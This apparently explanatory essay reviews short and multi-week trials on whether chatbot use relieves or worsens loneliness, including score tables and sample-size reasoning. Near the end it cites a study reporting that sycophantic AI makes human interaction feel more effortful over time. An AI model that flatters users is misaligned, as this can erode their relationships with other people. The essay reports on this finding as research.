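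The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the four-week experiment and socialised less. Participants, rather than the researchers, chose how long to use it, from about 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Something else that happened during the four weeks could therefore explain the link, as in any survey.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

The strongest evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from much shorter experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, using YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. Another group talked to a chatbot that claimed to be human.

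Afterwards, participants rated whether they felt more or less lonely and more or less connected. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean less loneliness.

| What people did for 15 minutes | People analysed | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 26 |
| Talked to a person | 46 | 33 |
| Talked to an AI chatbot | 54 | 34 |
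| Used YouTube | 37 | 37 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 64 |

The researchers concluded that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, and better than YouTube. The chatbot was only slightly ahead of YouTube on this measure, though, while every activity was far ahead of doing nothing. Sitting alone without a phone or a pet made people lonelier, according to a separate questionnaire they completed before and after. A chatbot will therefore look very good if it is compared only with sitting alone.

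The low score for the chatbot posing as a human is hard to interpret because only 37 percent of the people who talked to it believed it was human, and the researchers excluded the rest. Those who believed it may have been the ones who had the best conversations.

The other groups also lost many members. The researchers recruited 601 people and excluded 305 for failing comprehension checks. Such exclusions can undo the balance that random assignment creates. Before the 15 minutes began, the people assigned to do nothing scored 41 for loneliness, compared with 32 for those assigned to use YouTube. The results held when the researchers included the people who had failed the checks, so the exclusions probably didn't create the effect.

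People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. They predicted an average score of 44 but reported 34. Someone who has never tried a chatbot for company may therefore expect too little short-term relief from it.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness over seven days, which is the main evidence that AI companions help beyond a single session. A further experiment suggested that feeling heard explained more of the relief than how well the chatbot handled the conversation. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where one of the researchers teaches, described the relief as lasting "at least for a short time", and these experiments support little more than that.

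### Why the results seem to conflict

| Trial | Length | What the AI group did | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Talked to an AI companion | Person, YouTube or nothing | Relief similar to talking to a person |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Chatted daily with a supportive bot | Peer or journal | Same as journaling, worse than a peer |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Chatted daily with Replika | Word games | No overall effect |
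| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Used ChatGPT daily | Other versions and topics | Tiny differences |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Had daily personal conversations | Life as usual | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Kept using AI after a one-day break | Two-week break | Lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations |

A conversation with an AI can relieve loneliness right afterward without reducing it over weeks. Suppose a chat lowers loneliness by 10 points on a 100-point scale for two of a person's 16 waking hours. The average reduction over the waking day is only 1.25 points. A survey two weeks later, at another time of day, would probably show no effect. If the person also skipped a phone call to a friend because of the chat, missing the call could increase loneliness by more than the chat reduced it.

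Duration can't fully explain the different results, because De Freitas and colleagues still found a benefit after a week, while the UBC students showed none after two weeks. Another possible reason is how the studies asked about loneliness. A person can feel less lonely right after a conversation than before it and still give the same answer as last month when asked how often she lacks companionship.

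The comparison group probably matters more. Talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness more than sitting alone, about as much as writing a sentence in a journal, and less than texting another student. The relevant comparison is sitting alone for a teenager who would otherwise lie awake worrying at two in the morning, and being with other people for one who would otherwise have gone to band practice.

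The trials also differed in the type of use. The French participants added personal conversations with AI, while most of the Americans stopped using it for practical help. In both trials, the people who used more AI were lonelier and saw less of others, which makes it less likely that the harm comes only from confiding in AI.

Sample size explains much of the remaining conflict between the trials. The two that found harm over weeks were the largest of those in which the groups actually differed in AI use, and the two that found no effect had fewer than 300 people each. If daily AI use raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, small trials would miss the effect most of the time. I would be more worried about the conflict if a large trial had found no effect, or a small one had found a large benefit.

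Zhao and colleagues cite two further longitudinal studies, Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), as finding limited evidence of changes in psychological wellbeing over similar periods. The Ibrahim paper is titled *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Such an effect would matter for loneliness even if general wellbeing stayed the same, because people who find their friends more tiring may eventually see less of them.

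### Young people in 16 countries

None of these trials focused on people under 18. The average age in the OpenAI and MIT trial was almost 40. The UBC students are the closest match to the Gallup survey's older respondents, but they were starting university, when nearly everyone is looking for friends, so a random partner was more likely than usual to want one. A 16-year-old who has been at the same school for years might get less from texting a random classmate, particularly if he already knows they don't get along.

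Other results could be weaker or stronger among teenagers. The French adults ate more dinners alone, which is harder for teenagers whose parents expect them at dinner. But teenagers do much of their socialising around schoolwork, so those who ask ChatGPT for help instead of a classmate could lose more small interactions than an office worker would.

The French trial may eventually provide some evidence on the older half of Gallup's age range, because the researchers planned to analyse people aged 18 to 24 separately. If a tenth of the participants are in that group, the analysis could usually detect effects of about 0.16 standard deviations, but it might still miss an effect like the one in the American trial.

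Researchers have mostly not tested whether AI's effects differ between countries. Zhao and colleagues studied Americans, and Fréget and colleagues studied people in France. Young people in Japan and Brazil use AI much more often than young Americans. The American trial found tentative evidence that longer experience with AI makes its effects larger. If so, the effects could be larger in Japan and Brazil. They could also be smaller in places where people live with more relatives and so have more company at home.

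The trials also provide little evidence about people who choose AI companionship, because in most of them researchers told participants to talk to a chatbot. The third of Gallup's respondents who had used AI for companionship chose to do so themselves, and they report more loneliness than the rest. A lonely boy with nobody to talk to might benefit more from a chatbot than the average UBC student did, or he might be harmed more if it makes him stop trying to make friends.

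Testing this would take a lot of people. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

16 / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations and the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For an effect of 0.1, that is about 1,600 young people in each group, or 3,200 in every country where researchers want a separate answer. Gallup surveyed about 995 per country. Repeated surveys can reduce the number considerably, which is how Zhao and colleagues managed with 625 people, but the young people would still have to agree to let a coin toss decide whether they keep their chatbot.
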